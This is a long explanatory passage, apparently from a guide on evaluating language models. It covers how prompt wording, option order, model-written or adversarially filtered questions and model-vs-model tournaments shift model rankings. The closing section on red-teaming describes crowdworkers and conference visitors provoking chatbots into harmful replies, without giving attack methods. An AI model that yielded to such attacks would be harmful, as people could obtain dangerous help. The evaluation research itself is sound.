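Wording effects are easier to measure in models than in people. Someone who has just been asked whether to forbid something will remember that question when asked whether to allow it, so survey researchers have to give each wording to a different half of the sample. A model without a memory feature starts each conversation afresh, so an evaluator can put every wording of every question to every model. This removes the chance differences between two halves of a sample.

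In 2024, Sclar et al. and Mizrahi et al. showed that reformatting or paraphrasing a prompt could change models' scores. Mizrahi et al. recommended testing each model on several phrasings. The models in those studies are long out of date, so newer results are a better guide to how much wording matters now.

HELM, an established benchmark framework, typically gives every model on its leaderboards the same fixed prompt. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) used HELM to test six models on seven benchmarks with five kinds of prompt: HELM's own, a repackaged version of it, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and two that software built by trying out worked examples and, in one case, new instructions. When each model got its highest-scoring prompt, the order of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks.

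Some of these changes were large and others were within the margin of error. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4o went from 3 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to 6.5 points ahead. On a test of medical calculations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 13 points behind OpenAI's o3 Mini to 0.6 points ahead, effectively a tie. On MMLU-Pro, a test of reasoning in many subjects, o3 Mini went from 0.8 points ahead of Claude to 2.2 points behind, but chance could explain either gap. Averaged over all seven benchmarks, o3 Mini stayed first, but its lead over Claude fell from about 6 points to 3.

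Nearly all of the gain came from asking the models to reason. The average score was 60.5% with HELM's prompt, 61.4% with the repackaged one and 66.2% with the request for step-by-step reasoning. The most elaborate prompts raised it almost no further. The request raised the scores of five of the models by 4 to 10 points but did not help o3 Mini, which scored 73.2% without it and 72.7% with it. This is probably because o3 Mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering whether or not the prompt asks it to. Aali and colleagues did not test this explanation, and o3 Mini was the only reasoning model in their study. If it is right, HELM's fixed prompt favoured o3 Mini, because o3 Mini reasoned anyway while the other models mostly answered straight away.

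Smaller changes of wording can also suit one model and not another. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) describes an experiment in which six models graded 2,780 research papers from their titles and abstracts. The 58 prompts were similar, but some replaced "score" with "rate", "assess" or "grade", and others allowed fractional grades. For Google's Gemma 3, the correlation between the model's grades and a human expert's ranged from 0.18 to 0.28 across prompts with the same meaning.

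The prompts that worked best for Gemma were nearly the worst for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. An evaluator who refined the wording on Gemma and then used it for both models would have given Gemma a large, unintended advantage. Wording made little difference to Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1, both reasoning models, which fits the result for o3 Mini. The pattern is clearest for Gemma, which graded every paper ten times with each prompt. The other models graded each paper only once per prompt, and one person gave all the human grades.

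Wording also affected whether Gemma gave a grade. Some prompts told it to reply without words, but for some papers it began writing a review anyway, and the software cut the reply off after about 35 characters, before any grade appeared. If an evaluator counts such replies as wrong answers, the score measures both how well the model judges papers and how well it follows a formatting rule.

### Prompts, models and repeated answers

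In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) compared the size of wording effects with the differences between models. They asked 12 models for things to do with a plastic bottle, wording the request in ten ways and collecting 100 answers from each model to each version. An automated scorer rated how original the ideas were.

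The choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variation in originality and the choice of model for 41%. Another 11% came from differences between one model's answers to the same prompt. The remaining 12% came from particular prompts suiting particular models. This model-by-prompt interaction is the part of the prompt's influence that can change how the models rank.

If the effects follow a bell curve, these shares suggest that a test with one prompt would rank about one in six pairs of models in the wrong order, even with unlimited answers to that prompt. Averaging over ten prompts would reduce this to about one in eighteen.

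The estimate probably overstates the effect of rephrasing alone. Four of the ten prompts made small changes, such as adding typing errors or reordering the information, but others included instructions to play a highly creative person or to avoid generic ideas, which arguably set a different task. The study also used only one creative exercise, and wording can affect answers less when a question has one correct solution.

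How much the prompt matters depends on what the evaluator measures. The choice of prompt explained only 4% of the variation in the number of ideas, which the prompts did not mention. Differences between repeated answers from the same model to the same prompt explained 34%. Someone who tried two wordings once each and counted the ideas could easily mistake these differences for an effect of the wording.

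Some of the latest systems are much steadier. For *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues had five systems label 12,633 social-media posts as joy, sadness, anger or fear. They used four versions of the question, each with the options in a different order, so that every emotion appeared once in each position. For the three best systems, which included OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the scores had a standard deviation of about 1 point on a 100-point scale. A small model, Qwen3.5-2B, was clearly unstable.

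The language of the instructions made little difference to the three best systems either. The main instructions were in Italian, although the posts were in five languages. Switching to instructions in each post's language changed the three systems' results by less than 1 point. Older models were more sensitive to language. Piccolo and colleagues cite a study in which an earlier GPT-3.5 model did much worse with machine-translated prompts than with English ones.

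A standard deviation of 1 point is small, but leading models are often close together. If wording shifts two models' scores independently by about 1 point each, it shifts the gap between them by about 1.4 points. A 5-point lead under one wording is then fairly safe, while a 1-point lead could disappear under the next. Labelling an emotion is also a simple task with a short list of allowed answers. The result does not show that the same systems would be as steady on long or open-ended work. (For harmful requests, the wording can decide whether a model helps at all, as the section on red-teaming explains.)

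### Moral and political questions

Wording matters most when there is no correct answer, as in tests of a model's moral or political opinions. These tests often use forced choice, in which the model has to pick option A or B. Models can favour a letter or a position, so researchers commonly swap the two options in half of the trials and average the results.

Averaging can hide the bias that swapping is supposed to remove. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean and collected 40 answers from each model to each dilemma, with the options swapped in half of them. For dilemma *i*, let *P*ᵢ be the share of answers that favoured one particular side. A common way to summarise how firmly a model takes sides is

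$$E = \frac{1}{18}\sum_{i=1}^{18} 2\,\lvert P_i - 0.5 \rvert$$

The index is 1 if the model always chooses the same side of each dilemma and 0 if it splits its answers evenly on every one. A low value does not necessarily mean that the model is neutral, because a model that answers "B" every time, whatever B stands for, also ends up on each side half the time and scores 0.

Some models repeat the same letter even when the options are reversed. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 trials with the options in one order and in all 20 with the order reversed, so it chose opposite sides. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options moved, and chose the same side in 93% of trials. DeepSeek V4 Flash mostly repeated the same letter in both orders on all 18 dilemmas. Its index was 0.06, which would have led a reader to think it was almost perfectly neutral.

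Won and colleagues then changed how they ran the models. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek's index rose to 0.63, and it repeated its letter on 22% of dilemmas, down from 100%. Opus's index was 0.34 when the researchers used Anthropic's command-line program and 0.66 when they sent the questions directly to the model, both times without reasoning. Programs like this add their own instructions to the user's prompt, and a separate test indicated that such instructions can be enough to change a model's choices. An evaluator should therefore record the program and its settings along with the wording of the question.

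Won and colleagues point out that the higher figures are not necessarily the models' true values, because the figures could change again under other conditions. But the experiment does show that the low figures were not evidence of neutrality. Anyone who reports that a model is neutral should also report how often it gave the same letter in both orders. A finding that two models take opposite sides is safer, because a model that always picks the same letter averages 50% and so does not appear to take either side.

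Questions that ask for agreement have a similar weakness. Suppose a political test averages the answers to "taxes are too high" and "taxes are too low" to cancel any tendency to agree. A model that agreed with both would come out as a centrist. Reversing a question can also change people's answers. In twelve Dutch experiments, Kamoen and colleagues found that readers rated a text as more personal when asked how *impersonal* it was than when asked how personal it was. The average difference was 0.59 points on a roughly seven-point scale, but only five of the thirteen word pairs they tested had a consistent effect. An evaluator who uses reversed statements should publish the share of contradictory answers alongside the average.

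Forced-choice questions also exclude answers that many people would consider sensible, such as "it depends" or "I'd need to know more". The indifferent respondents in the "forbid" and "allow" experiments had to say yes or no, and the wording largely determined which side they seemed to take. Similarly, a model with no firm leaning has to choose, and its choice may depend on the position of the options.

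An open question allows answers that a forced choice rules out, and can give a different picture of the same model. Won and colleagues cite 2024 work by Röttger and colleagues, which found that a model's apparent values changed with how it was asked. Suppose two models both say in 90% of forced answers that an employee should report a colleague's mistake. When asked openly for advice, the first recommends reporting it in most of its answers, while the second usually sets out both sides and recommends nothing. The models score the same on the forced test, but an employee who asked them for advice would notice a big difference.

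Whether to use forced-choice or open questions depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Some software gives a model a closed list of options and acts on the answer, so a forced choice is realistic for testing that use. To find out what a chatbot tells people about politics, the evaluator should ask open questions in the words that people use. Open answers take more work to score, because a judge has to decide what each one recommends, and the judge may have its own biases. A forced answer needs no judge, which partly explains why the format is popular even where few users would ask that way.

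### One wording, the best wording or an average

An evaluator who has several wordings must decide how to combine them. One option is to use the same wording for every model. Another is to give each model the wording that suits it best, and a third is to average each model's scores over all the wordings. The choice can decide the winner, as in this invented example:

| Model | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Best | Average |
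|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 62 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 63 |
| B | 64 | 66 | 66 | 64 | 66 | 65 |

A leads by 6 points with wording 1, but B leads with each of the other three. A wins by 4 points if each model gets its best wording, and B wins by 2 points on average. If A had led under all four wordings, it would have won by any of these methods, and the evaluator would not have needed to choose between them.

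**Using one wording for all models** shows only which model does better with that wording. This is what a company needs to know if its software sends a fixed instruction that nobody plans to rewrite. But staff have usually adjusted the instruction until it worked well with their current model, so a new model may do worse only because the prompt wasn't written for it.

When a public benchmark puts every question into the same template, that template may suit one model better than others. Adding more questions does not correct this bias, just as it does not correct a judge's bias.

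Comparing models using **each model's best wording** supports claims about what they can do for someone willing to tune the prompt. Aali and colleagues argue for such comparisons because a fixed prompt tests a model under only one set of instructions and may understate its ability. This method favours whichever model gets the most tuning. A company announcing a new model has a strong incentive to search hard for a good prompt for its own model and run competitors' models with a standard one.

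Trying more wordings also tends to inflate a model's best score by chance. Suppose 20 wordings are equally good for a model, and each test score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 3.7 points too high on average. If the company tests a rival with only one wording, the rival's score has no such upward bias.

The best wording is also hard to identify. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, tested 20 prompts on three small models, each time with five random samples of questions. Even with 200 questions per sample, the most frequent winner came first in only one to three of the five samples. For Mistral on MMLU, a general knowledge test, a different prompt came first in each sample. Poor prompts consistently did badly, and the rankings changed mostly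 among good prompts with similar scores. Choosing the wrong one of these makes little practical difference, but reporting the winner's score on the same questions used to choose it overstates how good the model is.

Software that tunes prompts can fail too. In the HELM experiment, the more elaborate of the two optimisers had only 70 questions for MMLU-Pro, and its prompt lowered Llama 3.3's score from 64.7% to 56.5%. Aali and colleagues kept the test questions away from the optimisers, which is good practice, but then took the highest of each model's five test scores, so luck still had some effect on the results. It would be fairer to give every model the same number of attempts, choose its wording on one set of questions and report its score on another.

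Averaging a model's scores over many wordings supports claims about how well it works for people who phrase requests in their own way and don't tune them. The average favours models that perform steadily and penalises a model that does very well mainly with one particular instruction. That penalty is reasonable for most users, who won't know the instruction.

A model's average score across different wordings depends on which wordings are included. If most of them ask for step-by-step reasoning, the average will favour models that need to be told to reason. The evaluator should therefore treat the wordings as part of the target mix and take them from real requests where possible. Wordings also reflect the habits of whoever writes them. Survey researchers study this problem as interviewer effects, and a later section covers it.

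An evaluator can average over several wordings without collecting more answers than a single wording requires. With 500 questions and four wordings, asking every question in every wording takes 2,000 answers from each model. The evaluator can instead assign one wording to each question at random and give both models the same version, which takes 500 answers each. This applies the split ballot to questions instead of people. It measures each wording less precisely, since only about 125 questions use it, but the overall result no longer depends on a single template.

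For a public ranking, the best default is to average scores over ordinary wordings, because readers will phrase their own questions in many ways. A buyer with a fixed prompt should test that prompt. If the buyer's staff would adapt the prompt after switching models, the test should also allow a few attempts at adapting it to each new model. Scores from each model's best wording are suitable for claims about what a model can achieve, and evaluators should report how many wordings they tried for each model.

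## Letting models write or filter the questions

Writing hundreds of questions, with several wordings of each, takes people a long time, so evaluators often use an AI model to help. The model can write the questions, or evaluators can filter a large pool by discarding the questions the model answers easily. Both methods can bias the comparison if the same model, or a closely related one, is then tested on those questions.

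A model tends to score too high on questions it wrote and too low on questions that an evaluator kept because the model failed them. Suppose models A and B tie, each answering 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. Both fail the same 120 questions, and each fails another 80 that the other gets right. On the 800 questions that A answered correctly, A scores 100% and B 90%. A test written by A would resemble this set if A avoided questions it couldn't answer. On the 200 questions that A failed, A scores 0% and B 40%. Real models vary from one attempt to the next, so a second attempt would usually show smaller differences.

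### Models that write their own translation tests

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model gains by writing the test. The researchers chose translation, mainly from languages with little text online, because leading models still differ in how well they do this. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts for every language direction, such as 200 in Bemba, a language of Zambia, for translation into English. The instructions varied the topic, style and length at random. All three models translated every text, and the model that wrote the texts scored the translations from 1 to 6.

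The researchers turned the scores into ranks for each text and compared a model's average rank on its own test with its average rank on its peers' tests. If *r*ᵢⱼ is the rank of model *i* on the test made by model *j*, and there are *n* models, then

$$\text{self-bias}_i = r_{ii} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_{ij}$$

Rank 1 is the best, so a negative number means that the model did better on its own test. These are the average ranks over four languages (Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo), all translated into English:

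| Model | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 | −0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 | −0.550 |

Each model came first on its own test. Claude came last on both of the others and led by a third of a place on its own. (The ranks average less than 2 because tied translations share the better rank, and ties were common.)

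In this experiment each model was both writer and judge. To isolate the effect of writing, Xu and colleagues had MetricX, a translation-scoring program unrelated to the three models, score the translations instead. With MetricX as judge, self-bias was −0.124 for Gemini, −0.239 for GPT-4.1 and −0.093 for Claude. Writing alone accounts for about half of Gemini's self-bias, four fifths of GPT-4.1's and a sixth of Claude's.

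The researchers say the biases from writing and scoring amplify each other. Their figures support only the weaker claim that a model favours itself more when it writes and scores than when it only writes. In a separate test on texts written by people, scoring alone gave self-bias figures of −0.302, −0.443 and −0.303. These are not strictly comparable because the texts were different, but for Gemini and GPT-4.1 they are larger than the self-bias from both roles together.

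The formula also overstates how much a model's own test shifts its rank, because the peers' tests are biased too. For example, three equally good models would each have an average rank of 2 without this bias. If each model's test improves its own rank to 1.8, the other two fall to 2.1. The formula then gives 1.8 − 2.1 = −0.3, although each model's own test shifted its rank by only 0.2. A human ranking of the same translations would be a better baseline, but few people are available to judge translations from Aymara.

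### Why the writer has an advantage

Xu and colleagues propose two causes. One is that a model may avoid sentences it can't translate when it writes a text together with a reference translation, as all three models did in the main experiment. In support of this, translations scored better when the writer had also produced a reference. For Bemba, the MetricX error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73 with Gemini as the writer, but only from 4.07 to 3.89 with Claude. Easier texts help every translator, though, so this finding doesn't by itself explain why the writer gains more than its rivals.

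Self-bias persisted when the models wrote only the source texts. The researchers attribute this to each model's tendency to reuse a few stock patterns in a language it handles poorly. On a scale of 0 to 100 that measures shared sequences of letters, GPT-4.1's Bemba texts had a similarity of 37.8 to one another, even across topics, and about 32 to the other two models' texts.

Some texts broke down into repetition. The same four-word sequences recurred at least ten times in 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT-4.1's, but in none of Claude's. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, ended with a single word repeated dozens of times, which Gemini translated into sensible English as "various other activities". When translating Gemini's broken Aymara texts, Gemini kept the repetition in 90% of cases, compared with 94% for each of the other models. GPT-4.1 was no more likely than the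 others to remove repetition from its own broken Aymara texts, though there were few of them. Models tidying up their own texts can therefore explain only a small part of the bias.

If weak command of a language is the cause, self-bias should shrink where the models write well, and it mostly did. When they wrote in English for translation into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias was at most 0.15 in size and sometimes had the opposite sign. When they wrote general chatbot questions, self-bias for Gemini and Claude was close to zero in English and Korean and clearly negative in Bemba. GPT-4.1 didn't fit the pattern, with a self-bias of about −0.2 in all three languages. Self-bias is therefore less of a concern for someone who generates an English test with a strong model, but they can't assume it is gone.

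The proposed remedy is to generate more texts than the test needs and keep the most varied. From each model's 200 texts, Xu and colleagues took the 50 that least resembled the model's other texts and compared them with 50 chosen at random. With MetricX as the judge, self-bias improved modestly with the varied texts, from −0.207 to −0.170 for Gemini, from −0.240 to −0.195 for GPT-4.1 and from −0.053 to 0.045 for Claude. When the model that wrote the texts also scored the translations, the filter still helped Gemini but made almost no difference to the other two, so using an independent judge matters more than varying the texts.

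### Wrong answer keys

In subjects that have an answer key, unlike translation, the key itself can favour the model that wrote it. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests in mathematics, language understanding and commonsense reasoning, and compared these with established benchmarks. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models, both on the model's own test and on the established benchmark. They then subtracted the benchmark ratio from the own-test ratio, so a positive number means self-bias.

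The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the typical model gets 60% of the questions right, a self-bias of 0.103 equals about 6 percentage points.

Yuan and colleagues looked for the source of the self-bias by changing one component at a time. To test style, they had each model rephrase the human benchmark's questions. To test topic, they kept the model's own questions but had OpenAI's o3-mini, standing in for a human, rephrase and answer them. To test the answer key, they kept the human questions but replaced the human answers with the model's. In mathematics, the self-bias was 0.021 from style, 0.025 from topic and 0.092 from the answer key. The answer key accounted for about two thirds of the combined effect in mathematics and about four fifths in language understanding.

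A wrong answer key helps the model that wrote it because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. o3-mini marked about one key in eight as wrong. Suppose that 12 keys in a test of 100 questions are wrong, and that the model that wrote them makes the same mistake on 9 of those questions when it takes the test. It gains 9 points for wrong answers, while a rival that answers all 12 correctly gets no points for them. Since an answer key is a kind of judge, most of this self-bias is judge bias, and a fairly small part comes from the questions themselves.

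Silencer, the method that gives the paper its name, combines four repairs:

- The models share their lists of topics before writing.
- They rephrase one another's questions.
- Each model reviews its answer key after seeing how the others answered.
- The evaluator pools the tests, giving more weight to those that agree with the pool.

To set the weights, the evaluator starts with equal ones and calculates every model's score on the pooled test. Each writer's test then gets a new weight equal to the correlation between the models' scores on that test and their scores on the pool, or close to zero if the correlation is negative. The evaluator repeats the scoring and reweighting until the weights settle.

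Averaged over all settings, Silencer cut self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009 and raised the correlation with the established benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833. Most of the improvement came from pooling. In mathematics, the first three repairs reduced self-bias from 0.121 to 0.100. Pooling with equal weights reduced it to 0.022, and adjusting the weights reduced it further to 0.014.

Dilution explains much of this. With three models writing, each contributes a third of the questions, and a third of 0.100 is 0.033, close to the 0.031 that Yuan and colleagues found. With seven models the figure was 0.008. Dilution works only for models that all contributed questions. If five companies' models write the pool and a sixth company's model takes the test, the sixth has no questions of its own to benefit from. Weighting by agreement carries a different risk, because a test whose results differ from the others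 may be the only one without an error they share.

### A test that didn't favour its writers

Hasegawa, Imrattanatrai and colleagues (2024), in *ProMQA*, checked their own benchmark for self-bias and found no sign of it. ProMQA asks about videos of people cooking, with questions such as whether the cook has missed a step. The researchers compared GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on questions that each had written, with a person grading the answers:

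| Model | GPT-4o's questions | Gemini's questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 36.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.0 | 12.7 |

One set of questions may be harder than the other, so the gaps between the models are more useful to compare than their raw scores. GPT-4o led Gemini by 8.8 points on its own questions and by 23.7 points on Gemini's, so each model did relatively worse on the questions it had written.

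Two features of ProMQA may explain the result. People checked every question and answer, which removes most wrong answer keys. The models also wrote the questions from notes on what the cook had done but had to answer them from the video. Being able to write a question from the notes helps little with recognising the missing sugar on screen. The result fits Silencer's finding that wrong answer keys cause most of the bias.

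An evaluator who needs a model to write questions should choose one that isn't in the comparison and have people or software check the answers. An outside writer can work well when the models differ a lot. In a test by Xu and colleagues, Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude each produced a benchmark for three weaker open models, and all three benchmarks put them in the same order. If every available writer is also a contestant, the evaluator can pool their questions and publish the scores separately for each writer. (Crossed designs, in which every model answers every writer's questions, have a section of their own below.)

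### Keeping the questions that a model fails

Benchmarks become less useful when every model gets nearly everything right. One way to make them harder is adversarial filtering, which removes the questions that a chosen model, the adversary model, finds easy. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied a widely used version called AFLite. It works as follows:

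1. The evaluator trains the adversary model briefly on the task and uses it to turn each question into a list of numbers.
2. Many simple classifiers learn to predict the answers from these numbers, each from a different random part of the training questions.
3. For every question, the evaluator works out the share of classifiers that predicted the right answer without having trained on that question.
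4. The evaluator removes each question whose share reaches a set threshold.
5. The process repeats with the remaining questions until a round removes very few.

This filtering leaves questions that are hard to answer from the features the adversary model detects. Phang and colleagues ran the procedure with 18 adversary models on four tasks, two on logical inference and two on commonsense reasoning. They then tested separately trained versions of all 18 models on every filtered set. The models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, are tiny by current standards, so the exact figures are out of date, but the experiment shows the mechanism clearly.

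Filtering made the tests harder. On one inference task, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

The ranking of the models also changed from one adversary to another. Part of this was noise, because when 18 models score within about 10 points of each other, a few answers can move a model several places. Scores on the two commonsense tasks were more spread out, and there the stronger models still tended to score higher, though not in a consistent order.

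Some models shared a base with the adversary, meaning that both started from the same pretrained model. Nearly all of these models fell several places on the set the adversary had filtered, and none rose, which noise can't explain. The example at the start of this section shows why close relatives of the adversary score lower. B scored 40% on A's failures because it also failed 120 of the 200. A close relative of A that failed 180 of them would score only 10%, even if it were as good as B on the full set.

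The filter also tended to keep questions that people disagree about. Five people had labelled each question in the two inference tasks, and the stronger the adversary, the less they agreed about the questions that remained. Some of these questions may be legitimately hard, while others are ambiguous or mislabelled. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell which were which, but a comparison based on such questions partly measures how well each model guesses the majority's view.

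People can introduce the same bias when they write questions by hand. In the second and third rounds of ANLI, an inference test, paid writers tried to invent questions that RoBERTa-Large would get wrong. RoBERTa-Large later scored well below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored at about chance. A model is unlikely to score that far below chance unless someone has selected questions it gets wrong. Phang and colleagues draw only a cautious conclusion because their study included just two models that question writers had tried to fool.

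### Filtering with more than one model

Filtering against several models spreads the penalty among them. In the example, suppose the evaluator keeps every question that A or B failed. That leaves 280 questions, and A and B each get 80 of them right, so they tie again at 29%. Now suppose a third model, C, is just as good on the full set. It fails the same 120 questions that A and B both fail, plus 80 others that A and B both get right. C would score 57% on the filtered test, because its answers weren't used in the filtering. Comparisons within the group of adversary models or within the group of newcomers may be fair, but a comparison between the two groups favours the newcomers.

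A developer may announce that a new model has far outscored older ones on a hard benchmark. If the benchmark's creators filtered out questions that the older models answered correctly, the filtering explains part of the gap. Phang and colleagues advise against using the score of the model used for filtering to show how difficult a benchmark is.

An evaluator can measure the penalty by setting aside a random sample of questions before filtering. If the adversary models rank lower on the filtered set than on the random sample, and models of similar strength do not, the filter is the likely cause. Evaluators can't infer the size of the effect today from its size in 2021, because current models are far larger and make different mistakes.

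Filtered benchmarks can stay in use long after their adversary models have gone. HellaSwag, a commonsense test from 2019 that its creators filtered adversarially, was one of the yardsticks for Silencer. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, tracked how such tests age. They used a statistical model from educational testing in which the chance that test-taker *i* answers question *j* correctly is

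$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_j(\beta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

Here βᵢ is the test-taker's skill, θⱼ is the question's difficulty, and γⱼ measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The formula resembles Bradley–Terry, with the question in place of the opponent. For each question, the researchers took the difference between a skilled human's chance of answering correctly and a skilled AI model's. They reduced this difference if the best human players disagreed, which penalises questions like "What is a capital of Georgia?", where both Atlanta and Tbilisi are right. They also added a bonus for questions that separated strong test-takers from weak ones.

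A positive average means that a set is still harder for models than for people. TrickMe, a set of trivia questions, scored highest with 2020 models but lost much of its lead over the next four years. Two other sets had been easier for models than for people since 2022. The score does not measure whether a set favors one model over another, but its check on human disagreement would help with the ambiguous questions that AFLite tends to keep.

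### SKATE: models that set each other problems

A tournament in which models question each other could balance the biases, because every model both writes questions and answers its rivals' questions. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025) had six models write short computer programs and ask one another what they would print. Running the program gives the right answer, so an incorrect answer key can't favour the model that wrote the question.

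The game lasted 50 rounds. In each round, every model tried to write a question with nine plausible wrong answers. The prompt encouraged the models to write questions that they could answer and their rivals could not, and software rejected questions too similar to the same model's earlier ones. All six models, including the writer, then answered each question several times, with different wrong answers in a different order each time. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked clearly first under a rating system related to Elo.

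Across all the questions, models did not consistently do best on those they had written. Gould and colleagues then kept only questions that their writer answered correctly more than 55% of the time, which left none by Claude Haiku 3.5. Of the other five models, four did best on their own questions and the fifth came close. The researchers take this as evidence that models can write questions that favour them. But the filter selects each writer's successes, just as the set of 800 selected A's, so it would have produced some of this advantage even if the models had written their questions at random.

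A developer that has its model check the questions in a test before publishing it would apply the same filter. The check catches broken questions, but running the program would also catch them, without selecting for the model's strengths.

Questions from the four weaker models were enough to separate the two stronger ones, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4, and the ranking hardly changed when those two later added their own questions. However, the test covers a narrow skill, and a model that can run code would solve it trivially.

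### LivingArena: models that look for each other's weaknesses

In *LivingArena*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger tournament with newer models and a wider range of subjects. One model questions another for ten rounds and sees the answers to its earlier questions, so it can look for a weakness and return to it. Every question comes with an answer and a way of checking it. Three outside models must all accept the question before the opponent sees it, and a majority of them decides whether the opponent's reply is correct.

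The questioner gains a point if the opponent fails and loses one if the judges reject the question. The opponent gains a point for a correct answer. In the first eight rounds, the third and later successes in the same subject count for less, which encourages the questioner to try all six subjects: mathematics, code, science, humanities, language and logic. The ten models formed 45 pairs, and each pair played four games, with each model taking both roles, for a total of 3,600 rounds.

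GPT-5.5 came first at both answering and writing questions. It answered 98.6% of valid questions correctly, and 23.1% of the questions it proposed exposed a failure. Some models were much better at answering questions than at writing them. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, answered 91.3% correctly, but the judges rejected 30% of its questions. Among the rejected questions from all the models, some came with working that contradicted the answer. In others, the model had identified a flaw but left the question unchanged.

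LivingArena searches for failures, so a failure might reflect the questioner more than the model that answered. To test this, Chen and colleagues used the first two games of each pairing to find subjects in which a model had failed, then looked at new questions in the later games. They found that the weaknesses carry over from one questioner to another. When a different questioner asked the new questions, the model failed 18.3% of the time in subjects where it had failed before and 3.6% of the time in subjects without an earlier failure, a ratio of about 5.1. With the same questioner, the rates were 31.4% and 7.1%, a ratio of about 4.4.

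Some of this difference comes from models that are weak in general. GPT-5.2, which ran with reasoning switched off, answered only 66.6% of questions correctly. A model like that soon fails in most subjects and keeps failing in them, which raises the 18.3% without showing that the model is especially weak in any one subject. Comparing subjects within each model would separate general weakness from weakness in particular subjects.

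### How far the questioners' choices moved the ranking

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the ranking depended on the questioners' choice of topics. They ran six more tournaments, each restricted to one subject, and combined the results with equal weight. The combined ranking had a rank correlation of 0.976 with the ranking from a tournament in which questioners chose topics freely, and no model moved by more than one place. In another run, they removed the instructions to attack weaknesses and increase the difficulty. The correlation was 0.964, and the top five places did not change, though Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth to eighth.

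These controls show that the broad order is stable, but the order within a subject can be very different. GPT-5.2 came first in humanities and ninth or tenth in everything else. That first place means little, because the models gave only about 13 wrong answers in the 900 humanities rounds. The judges rejected about 130 questions in the same rounds, so the order depended more on writing valid questions than on answering them.

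No model in LivingArena answers its own questions, which removes the most direct form of self-bias but leaves a small imbalance. GPT-5.5 wrote the hardest questions, so it was the only model that didn't have to answer them. Based on the published rates, its opponents failed about 26% of its valid questions, compared with an average of about 10% for the other models' questions. Excluding GPT-5.5's questions would raise a typical model's accuracy by 1 to 2 points. GPT-5.5 led the second-best answerer, DeepSeek V4 Flash, by only 1 point, so the order of those two is uncertain, but its lead over most of the other models is much too large for this imbalance to explain.

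The best evidence that no single company's questions drive the ranking comes from an extension to 18 models and 12,240 rounds, in which GPT-5.6 Sol came first. When the researchers removed each company's models in turn, along with all the games those models had played, the order of the remaining models barely changed, with correlations between 0.991 and 0.999. This test would not reveal a shared bias, such as every model overlooking the same kind of question or the judges all accepting the same kind of mistake. No human experts have systematically checked the judges' decisions.

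A stable ranking can also differ from the one a buyer needs. LivingArena's ranking of the original ten models had a correlation of only 0.41 with Arena's. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first of the ten on Arena but sixth on LivingArena. LivingArena's overall rating rewards models for writing good questions as well as answering them, and its questions are ones that a rival expects the answering model to get wrong. The separate figures for answering are more relevant to someone choosing a model for ordinary requests, but even those come from questions that few customers would ask.

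## Comparing models by red-teaming

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system do something harmful, such as help with a crime or insult an ethnic group. Red-teamers may be specialists, paid members of the public or other AI models. Developers often summarise the results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful response.

Developers red-team a model to find out how it can fail, and increasingly to show that it fails less often than another model. Letting red-teamers ask anything helps them find failures, but it makes models hard to rank.

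One conversation in which a model leaks personal data proves that it can, however many other attempts fail. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of finding an "existence proof". Red-teamers who choose their own prompts also find failures that nobody thought to list. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Anthropic let 324 crowdworkers provoke a chatbot in any way they liked. The attacks included some surprising kinds, such as a small group about animal cruelty.

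When red-teaming is used to rank models, the ranking depends partly on which subjects the red-teamers prefer to test. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) sorted conversations from several exercises by subject. Requests for help with malicious acts made up 21% of the sample from Anthropic's exercise but only 1% of the sample from DEF CON, a hacker convention where the public tested eight models in 2023. Conversations about passwords and account security made up 0.2% of Anthropic's sample and 12% of DEF CON's. Neither exercise had set these subjects as its main target. A model that refuses to help with crimes but is careless with passwords would have looked safer in Anthropic's exercise than at DEF CON.

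### What an attack success rate estimates

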